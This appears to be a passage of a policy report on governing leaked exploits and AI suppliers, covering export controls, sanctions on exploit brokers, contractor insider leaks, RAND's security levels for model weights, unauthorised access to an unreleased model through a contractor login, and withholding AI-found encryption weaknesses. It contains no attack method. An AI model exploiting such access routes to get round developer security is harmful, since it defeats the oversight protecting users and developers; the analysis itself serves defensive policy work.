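RAND partly avoided the problem of missing cases because the owner of the exploits supplied a list that included those still secret. Nobody has a list like that for leaks. Even the longest interval in the table, Trenchant's two and a half years, is included only because the FBI learned that a foreign broker had some of the company's code.

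## What rules govern contractors, exploit sellers and AI suppliers?

Governments license exports, sanction brokers, limit what their own agencies may buy and put security conditions in contracts. They designed most of these rules for companies that trade openly. The rules do much less about an employee who copies a file or a supplier that installs a corrupted package, which is how some of the best-known leaks began.

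### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including Russia, that agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export each member should control. The lists have no legal force until a member writes them into its own law. In 2013 the group added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning software that evades or defeats a device's protections to take data or change how programs run.

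According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the export-control entry covers the platforms that deliver and command intrusion software, and the technology (in export law, the know-how) for developing it. The entry doesn't list finished exploits as such.

That second part alarmed researchers. When the US Commerce Department proposed a matching rule in May 2015, it received almost 300 comments, many objecting that the wording was too broad and would require licences for ordinary security work. For example, if an American had found the blank-password flaw in the hospital booking program and its maker was in India, the researcher might have needed a licence to get the flaw fixed. Explaining to the maker how to build the exploit could have counted as exporting controlled technology.

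The United States took the issue back to Wassenaar instead of amending its draft. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident, along with products that only provide basic software updates. They also narrowed the entry on platforms to "command and control" to fit malicious tools better.

The US rule that followed in October 2021 took effect on 7 March 2022, after a delay recorded in Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). It binds anyone exporting the listed items from the United States, but an exception lets them send the items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception generally excludes government users in a long list of countries and private users in a shorter list that includes China and Russia, although those private users can still receive items for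 vulnerability disclosure or incident response. It never applies if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission.

The Commerce Department expected the rule to have minimal impact, but DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) said the exception depended so much on the facts of each case that it would help only a narrow set of exporters. Both could be right, since few companies export these items.

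The rule would have affected few of the known leaks. If the components Peter Williams sold fell under the entry, sending them to a Russian broker without a licence was illegal, but he was signing contracts under a false name and would not have applied for one. The surveillance vendor PARS Defense is based in Turkey, which belongs to Wassenaar. Nobody has published whether the company needed or had a licence for the customer that used DarkSword in Malaysia. The US rule does not cover published software, so Metasploit and the open hacking harnesses are exempt. The entry probably does not cover general AI models either, because their developers did not design them specially for intrusion.

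There seems to be no study of whether the 2021 rule reduced sales. The overall market has not shrunk. Britain's NCSC estimated in April 2026 that some 100 countries had spyware or intrusion tools that could work against British systems, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). In 2023 the agency counted at least 80 countries that had bought such software over ten years. The counts measure slightly different things, and neither shows what would have happened without export controls.

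### Sanctions on brokers

On 24 February 2026, the day of Williams's sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, under Executive Order 13694, which covers harmful cyber activity from abroad. Its release, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, also names five associates. They include a company that Zelenyuk controls in the United Arab Emirates, a suspected member of the Trickbot criminal gang, and a second exploit broker, Advance Security Solutions, which operates in the Emirates and Uzbekistan.

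The State Department sanctioned Zelenyuk and his two companies under another law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* notes that this was the act's first use. The act applies to people who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy.

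The sanctions freeze any property the targets have in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them, and the Treasury can fine someone who breaks the ban without knowing it. An American researcher who finds a flaw independently therefore can't lawfully sell it to Operation Zero any more. This is probably the sanctions' most useful effect, because the theft charges against Williams would not apply to a researcher who had stolen nothing.

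It is much less clear that the sanctions hurt the broker, Operation Zero. The Hacker News reports that Zelenyuk probably set up the Emirati company partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts. Operation Zero paid Williams in cryptocurrency and says it sells only to buyers outside NATO, who have less reason to care about American sanctions. No published figures show whether its business has fallen since February.

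Sanctions can also be short-lived. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions it had imposed in 2024 on three senior figures linked to Intellexa, the maker of Predator spyware. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them in connection with Predator abuses.

The Israeli company NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus, provides better evidence that restrictions can hurt the companies they target. The Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, making it hard for American companies to do business with it. Michigan Public reports that NSO has spent close to $8 million lobbying the US government since 2020, apparently mainly to get off the list. A company wouldn't spend that much to escape a harmless measure, though some of the lobbying came before the listing.

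### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together over the trade in commercial hacking tools. It has produced a voluntary code for states and voluntary guidelines for industry.

*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) asks governments to license each export for a specific user and purpose, check the vendors they buy from, and consider excluding irresponsible ones. To limit leaks, it also asks them to encourage agencies and companies to secure their networks so that tools do not spread by accident, and to look for ways to stop former government hackers from using their skills irresponsibly. States should also define a process for deciding what to do with the flaws they discover.

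Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 27 states have signed the code. The industry guidelines followed on 11 November 2026, but only 14 of the 43 governments at the conference, including the United States, supported them. The guidelines call on companies to vet customers, control access to their tools, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. They carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply has to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

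Campaigners had asked for mandatory technical kill switches, according to Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). A kill switch would let a vendor disable a product after it leaves the customer's control. It might have helped if someone had passed on an intact copy. But the criminals who got the Coruna iPhone kit kept the exploits and installed their own malicious program, so a switch in the original program would not have stopped them.

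The code's clauses on security and former staff fit the Trenchant case quite well, but Williams had been selling for nearly three years before the code came out. It is hard to tell whether the code has changed anything since. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Starks that countries are acting on their own, with no clear way to track what they do.

### What US agencies may buy

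A 2023 executive order bars US federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or significant risks of improper use by foreign governments. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* points out that the order doesn't cover spyware the government makes itself, or mention purchases by state and local governments. The order also covers only complete spyware suites, so it wouldn't cover the separate exploit components that Williams stole.

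The order remains in force, but agencies judge for themselves whether they comply. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon in 2024. The Biden administration paused the contract to review it, and the Trump administration revived it in August 2025. A procurement notice shows that the contract closed in January 2026. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that ICE's acting director told lawmakers in April that he had approved the use of a commercial spyware tool, which he did not name, and certified that it met the order's requirements.

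By the time ICE revived the contract, an American investment firm had bought Paragon. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called this an "end run" around the order and warned that it did nothing to stop insiders at Paragon from misusing the spyware. The warning seems right as far as leaks are concerned. American ownership may reduce a foreign government's influence over a company, but it did not prevent the leak at Trenchant, which also belonged to an American company.

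No known leak clearly shows whether the order works. It may have led some vendors to stop expecting American business, which would reduce their incentive to develop new products. The waiver-like certification makes this effect weaker than the order's text suggests.

### What US agencies may keep

When a US agency finds a zero-day, it is supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies that hack and agencies that defend decide together whether to tell the software's maker. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps in the original 2010 charter. The other agencies have five days to respond, and the board votes if they disagree. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision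 every year, or within one business day of learning that a foreign state or criminals are using the flaw.

The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, 10 of which had come up for review in earlier years, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office did not know how many of the 39 had since been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

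Officials have said in the past that the process discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If the rate was 90% in 2023, the board considered about 43 flaws and kept about four. But the 90% would also include a flaw that agencies used for five years before disclosing it, so the figure is a poor measure of how long they keep flaws.

The review also leaves out many of the flaws most likely to leak, because agencies can skip it for a flaw they buy under a non-disclosure agreement. Sellers typically ask for such an agreement when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption tends to cover flaws held by several parties, any of which could leak them.

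The process matters most once a leak has happened. According to press reports at the time, the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue after learning it had lost the exploit, which would explain why the patch came out a month before the Shadow Brokers' release. Nothing public shows whether the US government gave similar warnings about Trenchant's exploits after the FBI found some of the code with a foreign broker in 2024. It may not have been required to, because the one-business-day deadline applies when the government knows that someone hostile is using a flaw, and a leaked exploit may sit unused for months.

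An administration can change most of this without asking Congress. The only part in law is the duty to report to the intelligence committees.

### Do strict rules drive sellers to other buyers?

A common objection to Western rules is that sellers can easily take their exploits elsewhere. If American and European governments make selling slow or risky, a researcher can sell to a broker in Russia or the Emirates instead, and the West loses both the exploit and any knowledge of who has it. Governments take this risk seriously, and the Pall Mall code asks them to coordinate their rules "to discourage strategic relocation by irresponsible actors".

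Advertised prices seem to support the objection, although sellers can receive much less. The Hacker News reports that Operation Zero has advertised up to $20 million for tools that break into phones. By comparison, Crowdfense offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. But Operation Zero paid Williams only about a third of the maximum his contracts promised.

But access to Western customers is valuable, and sellers who go elsewhere may lose it for good. NSO's lobbying shows how badly one large vendor wants American business. A company with investors and a known address also can't relocate as easily as a lone researcher. For such companies, the threat of losing government contracts probably outweighs the appeal of a more permissive market.

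The objection is more convincing for individuals, who can sell under a false name and may not have a Western government customer to lose. But a rule that slows lawful sales would have done little to push Williams abroad, because he already had a well-paid job in the lawful market. The rules also face a political difficulty because, as Martin notes, some participants in the Pall Mall talks thought Britain and France were restricting other states' access while promoting their own spyware industries. States that see the rules this way have little reason to turn away a vendor that relocates.

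### Safeguards inside contractors

Contractors that handle classified US information must vet their staff, give access only to people who need it, and run an insider-threat programme under a named senior official. Pentagon contracts also commonly require companies to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours and to require the same of subcontractors that handle protected information.

These rules depend heavily on the company's own management. Williams had a reassuring background, and vetting is poor at catching people whose circumstances worsen after they pass it. Dividing tools into compartments limits the damage an ordinary developer can do, but Williams had access to multiple compartments and to the logs that could have exposed him. The company seems to have treated him as someone who helped run the controls rather than someone who needed to be checked by them.

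His lawyer claimed that the exploits were unclassified commercial products. If so, the rules for classified information would not have applied to them directly, however dangerous they were. A government could close this gap by setting security conditions based on what a tool can do as well as how an agency has classified it.

Liability did not deter him either, probably because the chance of detection looked small. No government penalty against Trenchant's parent company, L3Harris, is publicly known. Losing valuable tools gives the company a reason to improve its security, but people whose devices were attacked with those tools would have trouble proving it and suing.

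Agencies have tried requiring two people for risky actions. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a large number of NSA files in 2013, the NSA said its system administrators would have to work in pairs when handling sensitive data. Another contractor, Harold T. Martin, went on taking classified material home until the FBI arrested him in 2016. Pairing may still help with administrators, but a rule for them has little effect on other staff with access.

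*The feds want private companies to take the fight to cybercriminals* (Robles, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US government announced a programme to give vetted companies a more active role against foreign criminal groups, supervised by the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. If those companies need exploits for this work, more organisations will hold them.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

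AI models have no equivalent of the contractor rules. The usual standard is a voluntary one from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
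| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

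In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that only some developers had committed to securing model weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's May 2025 standard aimed to stop most criminal groups but excluded highly capable states and sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, so it left out part of what RAND requires for SL3. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended only about SL2 for models that give substantial help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research.

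These are mostly targets, and outsiders can't check whether a developer meets them. A developer that stops at SL3 accepts that a determined state could probably steal its weights. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the White House told US agencies in a June 2026 memo to help guard leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. Those adversaries would have to include states that most companies can't defend against.

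RAND's security levels cover theft of model weights, which is not how the reported Mythos Preview leak happened. The Discord group behind the leak was close to the weakest attacker RAND describes, and it apparently got in because a contractor had a login. A developer could protect its weights at SL5 and still be exposed to this kind of access.

### Where AI suppliers' duties stop

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The reported use of Mythos Preview would not have qualified, because the group accessed the model, not its weights, and nobody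 is known to have been harmed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure the models and the infrastructure they run on. Developers that sign the voluntary code accompanying the Act also agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, and to choose outside evaluators with suitable security. These commitments bind only the developer, which may be in breach of them if an evaluator is careless. The evaluator would have broken only its contract.

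| Supplier | Related leak | What binds the supplier on security |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendor or contractor | Mercor; the reported Mythos Preview access | Its contract, and privacy laws that protect people's personal data |
| Evaluator | None confirmed | Its contract |
| Cloud host | None confirmed | Its contract, and general security law in the EU |
| Maintainer of free software | LiteLLM | Usually nothing the AI developer can enforce |

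The Mercor breach shows why privacy law is a poor substitute. People whose personal data was stolen can sue, and a few have filed a proposed class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people. Details of how AI companies train their models are not personal data, so if those also leaked, any duty to notify the companies probably came from Mercor's contracts.

Developers can use those contracts to demand separate logins, fast reporting and the right to inspect. Anthropic's 2025 standard required the company to document how models would stay secure in a partner's environment. But the contract terms are private, and a developer in a hurry to get training data may not insist on these protections.

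Lawmakers could copy the Pentagon's approach and make developers pass reporting duties down to every supplier with access to a restricted model. This would help only with improper use that the supplier notices, and neither the vendor nor Anthropic is known to have noticed the Discord group before Bloomberg asked about it. Detailed security requirements could catch more improper use, but a small non-profit evaluator can afford them less easily than a large cloud host. If the rules drive the evaluator out, the developer loses an independent check on what its model can do.

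## Should security research be reviewed or withheld before publication?

An employee who sells an exploit breaks a contract and usually the law, but a researcher who finds a flaw independently can usually publish it. In most countries, the timing of publication depends more on custom than on law.

### Who learns of a flaw first?

Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes all the details of a flaw immediately. The practice became popular in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, because software makers often ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them. Publication forced the maker to act and let users protect themselves, for example by disconnecting the product. It also left users exposed until a patch was ready.

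Most researchers now use coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish after a patch or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker patches in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. That extra month protects users less now that AI models can build some exploits from the patch alone.

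Since September 2021, China has also required the maker of a network product to report any flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it, whether or not a patch exists. Researchers need official agreement to publish details before the patch is released, and they may not give an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. In late 2021, Alibaba's cloud company reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, to the American foundation that maintained it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry too.

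Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the ministry shares these reports with bodies linked to China's main civilian intelligence agency. So the rule probably gives Chinese state hackers an early look at some flaws. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this early access had contributed to a rise in their use of zero-days. The timing of the rise is consistent with that, but nobody outside China can trace a particular attack to one of these reports.

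The EU's reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act, is much narrower. It covers only severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A maker has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Before the law passed, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that dozens of government bodies would have a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or steal. The final text lets a national team delay sharing a report for security reasons. The EU's list is also less valuable to a thief than China's, because attackers are already using the flaws on it.

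Websites that host code can also decide what stays public. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's proof of concept for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server that attackers were breaking into around the world. Critics accused Microsoft, which owns GitHub, of protecting its own product. Microsoft had released a patch eight days before the code appeared, but many organisations had not installed it.

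GitHub changed its policy that June after consulting researchers. It now explicitly allows exploits and other dual-use security code, but it may restrict content that supports an attack in progress, such as a malicious program that victims' computers download directly from GitHub. This seems a sensible distinction for a website to make. The content's owner can appeal a restriction.

### How long should the maker get?

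Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu published a model in 2008 of how long a software flaw should be kept secret. In the model, a public body sets the period of secrecy, and the software's maker then chooses when to release a patch. Releasing a patch sooner costs the maker more, but delay increases its customers' losses because attackers may find the flaw on their own. The maker bears only part of those losses, so without a deadline it usually takes longer than would be best overall.

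A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a deadline helps. Suppose customers of the hospital booking program lose an average of $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $9,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The maker bears a quarter of these losses through lost sales. A patch costs it $2,025,000 divided by the number of days it takes, so halving the time doubles the cost. The maker picks the patch date that minimizes its own total cost.

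| Policy | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Day 90 | $22,500 | $90,000 | $112,500 |
| Publish after 45 days | Day 45 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Publish at once | Day 30 | $67,500 | $270,000 | $337,500 |

Immediate publication produces the fastest patch but is by far the worst policy here, because customers are exposed to everybody for 30 days. The 45-day deadline works because the maker finishes the patch just in time to avoid the higher losses.

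If AI made it easier for attackers to find the flaw, secrecy would protect customers less. If losses before publication rose to $4,000 a day, for example, the best deadline would be 30 days. A shorter deadline would not help, because this maker would still take 30 days to patch the flaw, and customers would be exposed between publication and the patch. Cheaper patches would shorten the best deadline further.

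The example leaves out customers who are slow to install the patch, but the published model includes them. There is also some evidence that publication leads makers to release patches sooner. A 2010 study by Arora, Telang and two colleagues found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

### When does publication help defenders more?

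Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2020 paper that AI researchers had borrowed too much from this debate. They said the effect of publication depends on what attackers and defenders would have known anyway and what they can do with the knowledge. Publication adds little for attackers who would soon have made the discovery themselves or who lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders if they didn't already know, have people to work on a solution, and can find one that spreads easily.

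A flaw in a web browser usually meets these conditions, because rivals may well find it and the maker can send a patch to a billion users within days. Much AI research doesn't meet them. If a paper explains how to generate convincing fake news, no software patch can protect readers, and a defence might need new laws or habits, which take years. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that nobody should assume the same about AI research.

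Publishing a single flaw found by an AI model that can hack is much like publishing any other flaw, but publishing the method for training that model is closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's fake-news case, because no single patch would protect people.

In 2019 OpenAI tested a cautious approach to publication with GPT-2, a model that writes text. In February it announced the model but released only a small version, with 124 million weights, because it feared people would use the full model for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

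The delay did not keep the ability scarce for long. In August, six months after OpenAI's announcement, two recent Brown University graduates released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The current lag between closed and open-weight models in hacking tests is about as long. OpenAI used the time to study misuse and work on detecting the model's writing. Critics thought it had exaggerated the danger to get publicity. The absence of visible misuse doesn't show whether the caution worked, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to be much help in a disinformation campaign.

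### The NSA and academic cryptographers

Governments have restricted research on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping information secret, more than most other research. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had few rivals outside government. Then academics began to publish strong encryption methods.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, a professional society of engineers, warning that its planned cryptography talks might break arms-export law. He said he was writing as a private citizen. Stanford's lawyers thought two students might be at risk if they presented their work at a conference that October, so their professor, Martin Hellman, presented it for them. At MIT, the inventors of the encryption method RSA stopped mailing out their paper for several months while lawyers considered whether this was legal.

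The government also used secrecy orders, which stop an inventor from disclosing what is in a patent application. It imposed one in 1978 on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it within months, after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought an agreement with universities. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the NSA recommended voluntary review, under which researchers would send papers to the agency before publication but could ignore its objections. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent papers, but the NSA could not require anyone to take part, and public cryptography kept growing.

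Two secrets from the period show how long withholding can work. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly invented methods much like RSA. American academics published the same ideas about four years later. IBM discovered a powerful code-breaking technique in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. No one published it until two Israeli researchers did in 1990. A few specialists with a head start kept that secret for 16 years, but far fewer people were looking for such techniques than today, and none of them had AI.

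### The 2026 discoveries

The question came up again in late 2026, when AI models found new weaknesses in encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain encryption methods that internet users rely on. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, patching a single program cannot fix them. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

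Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Its notice, quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, cites recent discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Those operators already faced a 1 January deadline under the NSA's existing plan, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the call that day. In a separate statement, officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

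None of them named the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which together protect most internet traffic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

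Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack its models had found on some of the post-quantum algorithms themselves. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that the NSA has announced no plans to abandon ML-KEM, one of the affected algorithms. Publishing this result and withholding the other makes sense in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, because criminals can't use an impractical attack, while other cryptographers can check whether it becomes more serious before the world finishes adopting the new algorithms.

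### What did the NSA ask for?

Much less is certain about the government's response. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November.

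The sources also described proposals that would go much further, under which people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

Other reports broadly agree but differ on details. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the administration asked for a pause but that it is unclear whether every company complied. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the order to the week of the public warning.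 That is hard to reconcile with a pause that began in October, though there may have been several requests.

On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in one narrow field, so the denial and the reports may conflict less than they appear to.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
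|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Confirmed by both companies, the NSA and Britain's NCSC |
| The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards | Stated by both companies; outsiders lack the details to check |
| RSA or elliptic curves are affected | Advice from a briefed executive; no official confirmation |
| The NSA asked companies to pause research | Anonymous sources in several outlets; the NSA disputes the reports |
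| The NSA may require clearances and a first look | Two anonymous sources, describing proposals |
| Anthropic bars customers from this work | Confirmed by Anthropic |

The companies argue in their joint statement that testing models early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement doesn't mention a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more willing to defer to the government. He said on a podcast that who sees such work, and when, is a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make", according to Geo News.

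### Anthropic's limits on customers

On 8 December, Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography. The ban also covers solving the mathematical problems that this cryptography relies on, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*. Customers may still use Claude to add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption software.

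Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*, reports that the ban applies even to security partners Anthropic has vetted. The company expects its automatic checks to affect fewer than 0.006% of Opus sessions, but warns that they may block legitimate work in number theory or the design of new encryption.

The checks also cover attacks on the algorithms meant to replace today's. A cryptographer outside Anthropic probably could no longer use Claude for the kind of work Anthropic had published eight days earlier. This is an awkward time to stop such work, because governments and companies are hurrying to adopt the new algorithms and need to know whether they are sound. The ban makes more sense for older algorithms such as RSA, which are already known to need replacing.

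### Would a pause help?

The most common objection to a pause is that foreign laboratories will carry on. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geo News reports that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while Chinese models are, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones.

The discovery supports Soghoian's argument. If two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, a third with a similar model could probably do so too. The public warning makes this more likely by alerting every other laboratory that there is something to find, whereas GCHQ and IBM gave no such warning about their secrets.

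Supporters of withholding can reply that even a short delay gives people time to change algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own migrations, which were several years away, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. If the discoveries date from October at the latest, when Anthropic reportedly stopped work, and foreign models need the usual four to seven months to catch up, somebody else could find the weaknesses between February and May. With a 90-day lag, that could happen in January. Either way, a company that moves as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI might protect most of its systems in time, but hospitals and small banks probably wouldn't.

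These dates are very rough. A foreign laboratory would also have to look in the right place and spend enough on computing. Turning a mathematical weakness into a practical attack could take much longer. VandeHei reports that the American companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Delaying publication of a way to break encryption can't fully protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read later, and changing algorithms today doesn't protect email intercepted last year. A one-year delay would still protect a company's plans for its next product, but not an informant's name, which must stay secret for decades.

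### Who would be shut out?

A clearance rule would exclude many of the people who do this work. Geo News reports that the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers so that they could no longer read it themselves. The companies would have to seek exemptions or confine important research to American staff. Some of those excluded might take their skills to a foreign laboratory, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

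In 1987, the US government imposed a secrecy order on an identification method from three researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute, who had already presented the work abroad. The government withdrew the order after protests, reportedly with help from the NSA, which may have realised that the order made no sense.

A compulsory rule might also fail in court. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code, and federal judges found that they violated the right to free speech. The government relaxed the rules before a higher court made a final ruling. A company that depends on government contracts might follow an informal request without testing in court whether the request is legal.

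### Can the NSA be trusted with a first look?

The NSA also has its own reasons to want a discovery kept quiet, because a weakness in common encryption could help it read foreign messages. Wheatley quotes Soghoian telling Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

The NSA's record supports both halves of that remark. When IBM designed the US encryption standard of the 1970s, the agency helped make it resistant to the secret code-breaking technique but also pushed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key. Decades later, the agency promoted a random-number generator that many cryptographers believe contained a deliberate back door. NIST withdrew its support for the generator in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened those suspicions.

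In 2026 the NSA told people to abandon the weak algorithms, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies expected. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to wait. However, the NSA can still use what it knows against anyone who is slow to change. Oversight by an agency without a code-breaking mission would remove this conflict, but few other agencies have the expertise. The NSA's interest also goes beyond cryptography, since its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to all commercial AI models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

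### What defenders lose by waiting

Secrecy creates problems for defenders even when it works. Johnson describes how the missing details led to online speculation that RSA had collapsed and banks were days from disaster. Wheatley reports that bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value. Officials and companies then had to spend the weekend reassuring people.

But defenders need fewer details about an attack on encryption than about an ordinary software flaw. The maker of the hospital booking program can't write a patch until somebody tells it about the blank password. Replacement encryption algorithms already exist, so a hospital can start switching to them without knowing how the attack works. It would still benefit from knowing which algorithms are weakest, so it could replace those first, and whether a longer key would protect old equipment for a few more years. The companies could probably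 publish that much without revealing the method.

Withholding the method for a limited time therefore looks reasonable, provided the warning is specific enough to act on. The case for pausing the research is weaker, because a pause also stops American researchers from finding out how serious the problem is. The best argument for a pause is that an attack can't be stolen if nobody has worked it out. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and AI developers have mostly not promised to keep out the most capable states.

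Neither the companies nor the NSA has given a date for publishing the method or ending the reported pause. Without a date, organisations reluctant to pay for new encryption have little reason to hurry, much like the software maker in Arora, Telang and Xu's model. A date soon after mid-2027, when the two companies expect to finish their own migration, would put pressure on other organisations to migrate. It would have to allow for equipment that can't change that quickly, and it would come too late if a foreign laboratory published first.

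## Does restricting access to AI models slow attackers more than defenders?

AI developers and the US government have limited who can use the models that are best at hacking. These limits probably slow low-skilled attackers most and well-funded states least. They also slow every defender who isn't on the approved list, and nobody has measured whether they slow attackers or defenders more.

### Glasswing and trusted access

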